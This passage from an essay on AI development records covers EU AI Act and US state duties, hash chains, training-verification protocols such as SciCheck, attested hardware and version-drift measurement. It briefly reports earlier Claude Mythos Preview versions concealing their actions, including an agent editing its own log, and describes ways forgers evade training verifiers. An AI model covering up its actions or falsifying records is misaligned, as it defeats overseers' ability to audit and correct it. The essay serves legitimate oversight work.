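Many developers already publish either a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, test results and limits, or a longer system card. Ojewale and colleagues describe these cards as snapshots that summarise a model at one release, often compiled by hand from internal notes. Two successive cards may show that a model has changed, but usually not the order of the changes, what the developers tried and abandoned, or who objected.

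A system card can include some of a model's development history. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described how earlier versions had concealed what they had done. But Anthropic decided what to include, and readers have no complete list of versions to check the card against.

A developer also cannot expect to rebuild the missing history later by running the training again. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences build up over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore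 produce different weights. They conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

The same problem limits what a hash can prove. A checkpoint's hash can confirm that an investigator has the same file the developer logged, but not how the developer made it. It is still possible to recompute individual training steps and check that the results are close enough, as Suliman and colleagues' work on forged training data showed, but only if someone saved the intermediate checkpoints and batches.

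People also make events look more orderly when they record them afterwards. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that developers build datasets through improvised decisions and later describe them as an orderly sequence in which nobody seems to have had a choice. An entry written on the day can be self-serving too, but its author does not yet know which decision will end up in court.

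### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for certain listed purposes, such as deciding who gets credit or a job, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

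The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) will have to write technical documentation before release. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's website, lists what the documentation must contain, much of which resembles a development history. The provider must identify the version and its relation to earlier ones, describe how the system was developed, and give the reasons for key design choices. It must also explain what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it. Those responsible for the test reports must date and sign them, and the provider must describe relevant changes over the system's life.

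That would considerably help someone investigating the lending program, by showing what data went in, what the developers tested for and who signed the results. But Annex IV does not mention checkpoints or rejected versions, and a "description" of changes records much less than a log made as they happened. Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form instead.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act adds a duty that covers the system in use. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and substantial modifications. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the result.

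It is less clear whether Article 12 also covers training. The appliedAI Institute, in its engineering guidance on record-keeping, recommends tracking experiments and versioning data so that developers can trace an unwanted behaviour back to the training data. This is good practice, but a company could reasonably read Article 12 as requiring only a log of the running system.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Union also requires the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. So if a rejected loan applicant complains after a year, the bank may still have the description of the program but no log of the decision, unless a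 longer period was appropriate or another law required one.

The ten years also begin when the system goes on the market, not when the company withdraws it. If a system stays in use for twelve years, the company could lawfully delete its documentation two years before the system is retired.

### When a change counts as a new system

A development history can contain thousands of changes, but the Act attaches consequences to only some of them. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must treat the result as a new system and have it assessed again.

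Without an exception, systems that keep learning would constantly trigger this rule. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage published with the Act, therefore excludes changes that the provider set out in advance and assessed at the start. A bank could declare that it will retrain its lending program every month on new repayment data, and show how it will check each version for accuracy and discrimination. The monthly updates could then go ahead without a new assessment. Adding data on applicants' shopping habits would fall outside the plan and would need a new assessment if it affected compliance.

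This partly answers Nagaraj's worry that firms will hide changes to avoid a costly review, because a firm that plans ahead can avoid the review without hiding anything. But the provider is usually the first to judge whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and it has an interest in deciding that the change doesn't.

Providers of older systems have a similar incentive to play down changes. Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that launches its lending program in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as it can describe each later change as insignificant. Without a record of those changes, a regulator would have trouble proving that any of them was significant.

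The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to judge whether it complied. The power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. An order could protect checkpoints and logs that the company would otherwise be free to delete, but it cannot recover anything already deleted. The AI Office normally has five years to impose a fine, much longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

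### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. Its provider has had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left these in place. The law firm Kennedys summarises them as supplying documentation to the AI Office, giving information to companies that build the model into their own products, and publishing a summary of the training content. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce these rules after one year for new models (August 2026) and after two years for existing ones (August 2027).

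Providers can use the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories agree to document each model, update the documentation when relevant information changes, and keep earlier versions of it for ten years after the model's release. An investigator can compare the versions to see what the company changed in its own account.

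The Code comes with a form whose first fields, as reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, are for the model's name, a list of its public versions, and evidence of its provenance. This list leaves out models that the company uses only internally and the many intermediate versions it never released.

The *Model Documentation Form* divides its information by recipient. Companies that build on the model get their part without having to ask. The AI Office gets its part only if it requests it and states the legal basis and purpose, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. The information for companies includes the type and provenance of the training data, according to the relevant annex as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. So the bank with the mortgage assistant has some right to know what its supplier's model was trained on, but its customers do not.

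### The dispute over training-data summaries

Of these records, only the summary of training data is public. The AI Office published a mandatory template for it in July 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries in that form. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data elsewhere.

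Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five summaries they could find, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, and the Swiss AI project's for Apertus received top marks throughout. Microsoft's for Phi failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can do this without great difficulty, the richest companies can too. Five summaries are a small sample, and open developers risk less by describing data that they often publish anyway, but the result does show that the template is workable. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large companies were taking advantage of the year to August 2026, when the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it.

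California has a similar law, the Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, including whether the data contains copyrighted or private material. Orr describes the early disclosures as vague. OpenAI's, for example, mentions publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright owner could not use it to find out whether their work was included.

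xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and Orr reports that xAI is appealing.

Orr doubts that more detail would solve the problem, because a list of contents does not show why a developer included something or what alternatives they considered. Blankvoort and colleagues, however, see the European summary as the best available chance to learn what is in leading models. Which view is right depends on what the reader wants to know. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books mostly needs a detailed list. Someone investigating the lending program needs to know why the developers kept a variable that stands in for race, and Orr is right that a summary is the wrong document for that. The approvals and waivers in an audit trail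 are much closer to what the investigator needs.

### Safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of one, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A developer may remove trade secrets from the published documents but must then keep the full text for five years.

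New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These laws produce dated public statements that an investigator can later compare with what the company did. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A price-fixing agent or a discriminatory lending program would normally cause far less harm than that.

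Other proposals concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such auditors would still depend on whatever records the developer kept.

### Medical devices and cars

Two older regimes already deal with products that change after approval. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and specify the data it will use and the accuracy each new version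 must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

This is close to the European exception for planned changes. It also helps investigators, because the company must write down beforehand what it intends to change and how it will test the result. An investigator can later compare each update with that plan.

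UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to run an approved system for managing software updates. The European Union, Japan and others apply it. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any part that needed official approval, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may have to go back to the authority that approved the car. An identification number links the approved functions to their software, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number before and after every update. The register includes data for checking that nobody has altered the software.

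In the Etzionis' example of the speeding car, such a register would show which software the fleet was running in June, but not that the developers had trained it on recordings of drivers who speed. The regulation is also designed for changes that arrive as updates from the manufacturer, so it is less suited to a car that adjusts its own weights on the road.

### Where the duties stop short

The main records that the European and Californian laws require can be set side by side.

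| Record | What it covers | How long to keep it | Who can see it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for high-risk systems | Mostly development, with later changes | 10 years from release | Authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU automatic logs for high-risk systems | Use | At least 6 months | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
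| EU documentation for general-purpose models | Development | 10 years from release, under the Code | AI Office on request; companies building on the model see part | August 2025 |
| EU training-data summary | Data | Public document | Everyone | August 2025 |
| California training-data summary | Data | Public document | Everyone | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 reports | Safety assessments and incidents | 5 years for text removed from public versions | Public, except incident reports | January 2026 |

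The lending program is the most fully covered of the cases in the previous section, because the European list of high-risk uses includes credit decisions about individuals but not retail pricing or share trading. The provider of the underlying model has to document it, but the high-risk rules would not require the merchant or the investment firm to keep a history of the agent, its instructions or the versions they rejected. Competition and financial law may require other records, though these were not designed to explain how a model came to behave as it did.

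The AI Act leaves vehicles largely to vehicle-approval legislation, so its rules on documentation and logs do not apply directly even to an AI system that controls a car's brakes.

The public sees very little of this material. However, the Omnibus allows bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, to obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A rejected loan applicant could therefore benefit from the technical file without reading it, if a regulator requests it.

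### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Storing checkpoints should cost little compared with training, although developers object that all this is expensive. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, so at two bytes each a checkpoint takes 64 gigabytes. Saving one a day for the 56 days it took to make the model would require about 3.6 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them all for ten years would cost about $8,600. Renting 1,024 graphics processors for the same 56 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.75 million. A copy from which training can resume is several times larger, and a leading commercial model may well be bigger than Olmo, but such a model also costs far more to train.

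Staff time is probably the greater expense. Staff have to record why they approved a dataset or waived a test, and a busy team will be tempted to write "approved as discussed." A popular system can also generate millions of usage log entries, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that companies will need software to search and summarise them.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection to publishing a history than to keeping one. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of data sources and failed experiments. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company publish only a signed reference to each record, with version numbers and hashes, and keep the contents private. An auditor who later gains access can then confirm that the company is showing them the same record. The European rules are simpler and let most documents stay with the company until an authority asks for them. Both approaches leave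 the evidence with the company, so they work only if it cannot quietly rewrite the record before someone inspects it.

Privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because protecting it can mean deleting the evidence. The Omnibus allows a company to use sensitive data such as race to find and correct bias in a high-risk system, under strict conditions. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and it must keep a record of why it needed the data. An investigator two years later may therefore find the reasons for the test but not the data needed to repeat it. The company can reduce the loss by keeping the test program, the overall results and the versions of the model that it tested.

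Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about a conversation instead of its text, removing personal details, and recording who reads the logs. Hashes also give some protection, but anyone who suspects that a customer typed a particular short question can hash that question and look for a match. Investigators also can't read a conversation from its hash. If the bank logged only hashes and kept no copy of the conversation, investigators could use the history to verify a transcript that a customer had saved, but not to learn what the assistant told a customer who had saved nothing.

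## Making the record hard to falsify

A bank that keeps its own development history also decides what to give a regulator who asks for it. Before relying on the record, the regulator needs to know that its entries were true when staff wrote them, that nobody has edited it since, and that it leaves out nothing important. A record can have any one of these properties without the other two.

In the lending program example, suppose the bank is being sued in October and produces an entry, dated March, recording that the developers removed zip codes from the training data. A manager may have added that entry the week before. The developers may have written it in March but left the zip codes in. Or they may have removed them, then trained a second version with zip codes and released it without logging it, in which case every entry is accurate but the record is still misleading because it omits the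 released version.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash chain can expose the manager's late addition. Its fingerprints, called hashes, come from a cryptographic hash function. SHA3-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing one character in the file changes about half of the bits. Cryptographers call the function collision resistant because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

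The library that Ojewale and colleagues released chains log entries. Nagaraj chains the models themselves. With Wₜ for the weights after update t and Bₜ for the batch of data used in that update, the chain is

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))

Each hash depends on the current weights, the current data and the previous hash, and so on everything that came before.

This is easy to follow by hand with small numbers. Suppose a model has a single weight and a crude hash function replaces the real one. The crude function multiplies the weight by 31, the previous hash by 17 and the batch's hash by 5, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The last column shows what happens if the owner later changes the weight at update 1 from 15 to 16 and recalculates.

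| Update | Weight | Batch's hash | Sum | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | none | 372 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 465 + 1,377 + 20 = 1,862 | 19 | 50 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 434 + 323 + 45 = 802 | 26 | 68 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 558 + 442 + 10 = 1,010 | 40 | 75 |

With the crude function, an owner who changed the first weight to 16 could hide it by also changing the last weight from 18 to 20, and the chain would end in 40 again. A real hash function must not allow this, and nobody knows how to find such a compensating change with SHA3-256.

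Nagaraj ran the same kind of test with SHA3-256 on a classifier with 24 weights and a chain of ten updates. Adding 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recalculating changed all eight hashes from step 3 to step 10. This illustrates a known property of hash functions but doesn't test the chain against an inventive attacker. The model's small size hardly matters, because a hash function works on any file. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 64-gigabyte checkpoint of the larger Olmo model would take about a minute, which is too slow to do after every training step but easily fast enough for a checkpoint saved once a day.

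### Who holds the last hash

A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find no error in either the version that ends in 40 or the one that ends in 75. An owner who controls the whole record can therefore rewrite an old entry and recalculate everything after it without the program detecting the change. Nagaraj's proof that tampering is detectable assumes that the outside validator already holds the last hash. Someone who first sees the chain in October can't reject 75, because they have no record of the original 40.

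How often the outsider receives the hash also matters. If the bank sends its regulator the latest hash every quarter, it can freely rewrite anything it has logged since the last delivery. Sending a hash every day shortens that window to a day, and each hash is only 32 bytes.

A digital signature adds evidence of who issued a record. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so a bank that signs its hashes can't easily disown them later. But a signature doesn't prove the date, because the bank can sign a new version of its March record in October and write "March" on it. To prove the date, someone else has to receive the record in March or countersign it with the time.

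An append-only log can do this for many companies at once. It is a service that accepts new entries and lets anyone check that the old ones are still there unchanged. Nagaraj compares the weight chain to a blockchain, but with a single validator checking entries instead of a network of computers that must agree on each one. This costs less to run but makes the validator a weak point. A dishonest owner could also show one chain to a bank regulator and another to an equality regulator, and neither would notice unless they compared their last hashes, which is easy if the hashes are published.

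A company can cover many files with one published hash by using a Merkle tree. It hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Pairing 1,024 checkpoints takes ten rounds, so the company can later prove that one checkpoint was included in the published root by supplying that checkpoint and ten other hashes. An investigator can then examine one checkpoint without seeing the other 1,023.

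The same precautions also help protect the record from the model itself. An AI agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit its own log, and earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview did sometimes cover up what they had done. If a separate program writes the log and sends the hashes to a machine that the agent can't reach, the agent can't secretly rewrite old entries. It might still block new entries or feed the logging program false information.

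Someone also has to keep the files. If the bank deletes the March checkpoint, the chain still proves that some model existed in March, but an investigator can't test that model.

### Records that were false from the start

A chain protects false entries from alteration just as it protects true ones. Nagaraj considers a company that prepares a decoy model which meets every requirement, reports the decoy's hash, and serves customers a different model. The chain passes every check because nobody has altered it.

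Even an honest company's record can look much like a falsified one to an outsider. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a registry the team built while further training the DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. The registry covers two rounds of training, conversion of the weights to another format, deployment and evaluation. As soon as each stage finishes, the software records its file paths, settings and preceding stage. It also grades every link between stages. A link is exact if the later stage read the earlier stage's record, weaker if the software only found matching file paths, and "missing" if there is too little evidence.

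Marking the gaps is good practice, and the registry shows that such a record is feasible for very large models. But the scheme uses no hashes, signatures or outside checks, and staff can register old runs later. A path would also still match if somebody replaced the file there. The registry helps the team find its own mistakes, but a regulator would have to trust the team to have recorded everything accurately.

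### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can test whether a training record is true by repeating part of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and logs the data used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the logged data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

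Researchers later found ways to construct logs that pass the check with less work than honest training, as *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) recounts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training examples unusually well, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint fits the data that the trainer claims to have just used. The trainer also commits in advance to the random seed for the run, which leaves less room to choose convenient randomness afterwards. The paper reports that these methods caught every attack known at the time. Suliman and colleagues later found that forged datasets leave errors well above ordinary hardware noise, which also helps the verifier.

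Much depends on how closely the weights from two training runs must match. A strict limit rejects honest trainers, because two honest runs never end with the same weights. Most runs start from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different models that can be equally good. Even with the same starting weights and data, small rounding differences build up over a long run.

The differences between a training run and a repeat of it usually stay small over a short stretch. A verifier can't repeat a whole run and compare the final weights, but can repeat fifty steps from a saved checkpoint and expect to get weights very close to the trainer's.

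### How SciCheck works

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who check each other's work. A scientist may experiment freely before posting a "blueprint" that fixes the data, model design and procedure for one training run. The scientist then trains the model while a second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model from the same blueprint.

The trainer splits its run into segments of 50 steps and saves the starting checkpoint, a list of the batches and the final weights for each segment. After each epoch, which is one pass through the data, the trainer puts these records into a Merkle tree and commits the root to a shared ledger. After the commitment, a random draw determines which segments the verifier will check. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

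For each of the ten chosen segments, the verifier repeats the 50 steps and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting weights, w′ is the final weights that the trainer committed, and ŵ is the final weights that the verifier reached. The error e is the gap between the two sets of final weights as a fraction of the distance the weights moved. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the trainer did no training and committed the starting checkpoint as the final one too. The verifier sets the limit on e by repeating segments of the reference run and multiplying the largest error by ten.

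The other half of SciCheck is a "judge" that compares statistics from every training step with those from the reference run, without needing checkpoints. Part of it is a small neural network that checks for unusual patterns. Another part measures the effective signal, η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient across all the weights.

The effective signal helps detect sabotage that reverses the direction of some adjustments. If an attacker flips each adjustment with probability s, the mean shrinks to (1 − 2s)ḡ because the flipped adjustments cancel an equal share of the others. The average squared size stays the same, so the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Flipping 10% of the adjustments leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects a run with less than 40% of the reference run's signal,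 so this test reliably catches the 30% attack but mostly misses the 10% one.

### What SciCheck caught

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on three kinds of small network with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Their main experiment had 1,620 training runs, some honest and some with flipped adjustments, corrupted training data or a made-up ending. Using both halves of SciCheck, they caught every run with flipped adjustments or corrupted data. They wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one network, an image classifier, and none for the other two.

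Made-up endings were harder to catch. If a trainer fakes a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k segments at random, the chance that the faking goes undetected is at most (1 − s)ᵏ, provided that every faked segment would fail the check. With ten checks, the results came close to this formula.

| Share of the run faked | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
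| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 dishonest runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws hit a faked segment. In the other, a draw hit a partly faked segment, with 35 genuine steps out of 50, but its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65. The limit was that high because hardware noise makes the image classifier's calculations hard to reproduce exactly, and this can let some faked work pass.

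Re-running segments caught nearly all of the falsified runs that were detected. At the default settings, the judge's neural network rejected almost no runs, and none of the statistical methods could distinguish runs with made-up endings from genuine ones. The trainer reports the statistics, so a dishonest trainer can copy them from a genuine run. Even after the researchers tuned the judge for each type of network, it scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on its own, on a scale where a perfect check scores 1 and rejecting every run scores 0.40. The full system scored between 0.91 and 0.98. A verifier with access to checkpoints therefore has little reason to use the judge.

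Verification also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as one retraining, mostly because of the reference run, whereas re-running ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. One training run of the larger Olmo model costs about $2.75 million, so the full procedure would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million. Re-running a randomly chosen 1% of the training would cost about $27,500, plus the cost of some honest repeats to set the limit. Nobody has shown that this works on a model as large as Olmo, which is 64,000 times the size of the largest network in the tests.

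Re-running segments is a good way to catch someone who faked a large part of a run, but an investigator looking for unlawful conduct may need to find a much smaller change, because the training that made a model discriminate could be very short. If a trainer tampers with a single segment, the chance of catching it equals the share of segments that the verifier repeats, so a 95% chance would require repeating 95% of the training. In these tests, the verifier repeated between 1.5% and 12% of segments.

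The protocol also needs repairs before anyone could rely on it. If the number of draws is fixed at ten and they become known one epoch at a time, a trainer who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. The protocol doesn't yet require each segment to begin where the last one ended, or the final segment to end at the submitted model, so a trainer could commit one run and submit a model from another. Comparing hashes at these points would fix this. The tests didn't include the ledger, or forgers who design their logs to survive re-running.

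Even with these repairs, a successful check would show only that the committed data and steps produced the committed weights. It wouldn't show whether the company had a licence for the data, or why the company chose that data. It also wouldn't reveal the manager's rejected pricing agent, because SciCheck deliberately lets trainers run experiments without recording them.

### A neutral platform

A record is sure to be complete only if the owner cannot train a model without leaving an entry. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype in which a third party runs the training and writes the record. The record is called an AI bill of materials, after the parts lists that manufacturers keep.

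A developer uploads the dataset, model and settings to the platform but can't run their own code on it. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the software and settings, and signs the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and confirm that a dataset or model matches its entry. The platform does this for every job, so the developer can't skip it.

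Hashing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The jobs were small and ran on one consumer graphics card, so this is weak evidence of how long it would take to hash a terabyte of data. But hashing happens once per file, while training goes through the data repeatedly, so the extra time should remain a small fraction of the total.

The restrictions on developers may matter more. The prototype accepts only approved classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that custom code would undermine the guarantees, since a developer could use it to bypass the logging or falsify the record. A leading laboratory would find such a platform very hard to work with because it constantly changes its training code. The platform could be practical for a bank that regularly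 retrains a standard lending model.

Customers and regulators have to trust the operator instead of the developer. They rely on a single signing key, and anyone who stole it could sign false records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping keys in dedicated secure hardware and, in future, adding a public log such as Rekor, which software developers already use to record signatures. They also imagine a consumer protection agency backing the platform. The platform records what went in but doesn't evaluate it, so a biased dataset that is correctly formatted will still get through. It also records only the jobs that developers bring to it, so it will have no record of the zip-code version if the bank trains that on its own computers.

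### Hardware that signs the record

Another approach lets the owner run the training but has the hardware keep the record. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The processor measures what it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

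Nagaraj would run both training and everyday use inside such an environment. At each update, the processor would sign hashes of the old weights, the change to them and the training batch. It would also sign each of the model's answers together with the hash of the current weights. A company that served customers with an undeclared model would have no valid signature for its answers.

This guarantee holds only if nobody has broken into the hardware, the people checking reject every unsigned answer, and nothing changes an answer after it leaves the protected area. Nagaraj expects the third condition to be the most likely to fail in practice. For example, the lending program might approve an applicant inside the protected area, and ordinary software outside it might then reject everyone from certain zip codes. All the signatures would still be valid, so someone would have to test the decisions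 that customers actually receive to find the problem.

Researchers have built several systems of this kind. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which uses Intel's protected environment to log training and use, and AICert, which links the settings, data and final weights to a measurement of the machine taken as it starts up. AICert supports fine-tuning only inside one predefined software package. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems need special hardware and make users dependent on its manufacturers, and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these protected environments.

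In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further and propose changing the AI chips themselves. Each chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sees everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the chip. The design is mainly meant for agreements between countries that don't trust each other, so they want it to be public and to withstand attacks by governments.

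The second processor would issue signed receipts, each recording which data the chip processed, how, and with what result. Since one chip's output becomes another's input, an auditor could follow the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting weights. The receipts could include hashes of the training data, so the bank could prove which datasets went into the lending program. The processors could also combine detailed receipts into a simple statement, such as the total computation used, and keep the rest private.

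Receipts could also help show that a company did not run a secret job. If a data centre can perform a known amount of work in a month, and the receipts for its declared jobs add up to that amount, it had no capacity left for anything else. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It is better at ruling out large secret training runs than small ones. A cluster of 1,024 processors provides 737,280 processor-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts account for 99% of them, the missing 1% still equals more than seven hours on the entire cluster, which may be plenty of time to fine-tune a model to behave badly.

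Petrie and colleagues call the system FlexHEG, and it is still a proposal. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security. They also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are. They think it is probably possible to stop someone from disguising the results of undeclared computation as ordinary training data, but how to do so is still an open problem. Receipts would prove that the bank trained on zip codes but not why, because a chip can't detect its user's intentions.

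### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In training, a company could use one to show that applying the published procedure to one set of weights and one batch gives the next set of weights, while the verifier sees only the hash of each. If this worked for a whole run, the company could prove that its record was true without showing anyone its model or data, and nobody would have to trust a platform or a chip.

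Nagaraj suggests a narrower proof, in which the company would show that the model behind a published hash has moved back towards the range of models the validator approved. If the underlying proof system is sound, producing a valid proof of a false statement would be infeasible.

Nagaraj says these proofs take a lot of computation for large networks, and recommends them only for major updates, with signed answers and regular testing for minor ones. Nagaraj also claims they are already feasible for major updates but gives no measurement, so this is best treated as a hope for now, at least for the largest models. A proof also covers only the training that the company chose to commit. It can't show that no other model exists, or that the hashed data was lawful.

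### Choosing between the methods

The evidence for these methods comes from very different scales, and each relies on somebody's honesty.

| Method | What it mainly supports | Where it has been tried | Cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain (Nagaraj) | No later edits | 24 weights, though it works on any file | Very low | Whoever holds the last hash |
| In-house registry (*SLAI T-Rex*) | Tracing versions | Up to 1.6 trillion weights | Little extra work once automated | The developer |
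| Re-running segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | Truth | Up to about 500,000 weights | Low for segments; 1.5–2.3 retrainings for the full system | The verifier |
| Neutral platform (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | Truth and completeness for jobs on the platform | Small jobs on one graphics card | About 0.4 seconds per job | The operator |
| Hardware receipts (Petrie and colleagues) | Truth and completeness for equipped chips | Proposal | New chips and inspections | The chip's designers, makers and inspectors |
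| Zero-knowledge proofs (Nagaraj) | Truth without disclosure | Proposal | High for large models | The proof system |

A developer of any size can start a hash chain now and send the latest hash to an outsider every day, and there is little excuse for not doing so. Saving checkpoints and batch lists is also affordable, and a developer who discards them can never re-run segments of training to check the record, even if better methods become available.

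Completeness remains the record's weakest point for large models. An owner who knows that old entries are hard to change would do better to do the incriminating work on computers that the record doesn't cover. Investigators can already use ordinary business records to check roughly whether the development history accounts for all the computing an owner used. If the owner rented its processors, the cloud company's invoices show how many hours it paid for, and the history should account for those hours. Companies that own their data centres have no such invoices, though their electricity bills may give some indication.

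## Measuring how behaviour changes from version to version

An investigator with a complete and accurate training record would know which versions of the bank's mortgage assistant existed, but not when it began to recommend unsuitable loans. To find that out, someone has to ask every version the same questions and compare the answers.

### The reference set and the size of a step

Nagaraj describes how a company could automatically measure changes in a model's answers. The company and its validator first agree on a fixed list of inputs, called a reference set. Because the approved model's answers to the same input can vary, they record the probability of each possible answer. After every update, software runs the new version on the same inputs and calculates how far the probabilities have moved.

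The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, the software divides the old probability by the new one and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the old version gave it. For one input, with y standing for each possible answer in turn, that is

d = Σ p_old(y) · ln( p_old(y) / p_new(y) )

The divergence for the whole reference set is the sum of the divergences for its inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities have stayed the same, and it is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

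Nobody can list every text that a model might write, so a company would normally sort the answers into a few categories. Suppose one item in the bank's reference set is a customer asking for help to overstate their income on a mortgage application, which the bank forbids. The approved version refuses with a probability of 0.9, and three updates lower this to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. For the first update,

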